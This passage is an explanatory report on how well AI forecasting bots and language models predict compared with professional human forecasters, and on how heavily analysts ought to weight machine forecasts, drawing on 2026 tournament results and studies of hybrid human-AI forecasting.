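In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Any remaining gap between the teams is probably much smaller than in 2025, though this result does not prove that they are equally good. On a second benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds a similar result when comparing AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

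As machines improve, analysts who keep discounting them by the same amount lose more accuracy. The table assumes that an analyst's numerical estimates are typically off by 10 and that the machine's errors are unrelated to the analyst's. It compares the best weight, calculated from the formula, with the weight of 0.14 that Abeliuk and colleagues found.

| Machine's typical error | Analyst's error after ignoring the machine | With a weight of 0.14 | With the best weight |
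|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.6 | 4.5 |

A weight of 0.14 is nearly ideal when the machine is half as accurate as the analyst. It captures less than half of the possible gain when the machine is equally accurate, and less than a third when the machine is more accurate.

People without a strong forecasting record may already forecast less accurately than language models. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports an average error of 14.7 for 35 people who worked alone, compared with 4.6 to 7.1 for four language models. Working with a model did not help everyone. The most successful users scored higher than the others on intellectual humility, but general cognitive ability did not predict who would be accurate with a model. An agency should therefore not assume that its most intelligent analysts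 will make the best use of a machine.

Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. An agency that shows analysts several models should therefore select them by their track records, since adding weak ones can make the combined forecast worse.

None of this measures anchoring, because the professionals and the bots competed separately. Parity on public questions also may not hold for Country X, where the analyst and the machine may have access to different reports. Even on public questions, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026. An analyst that good has reason to rely on the machine less than colleagues do, but few analysts have a scored record from which they could judge whether they are that good.
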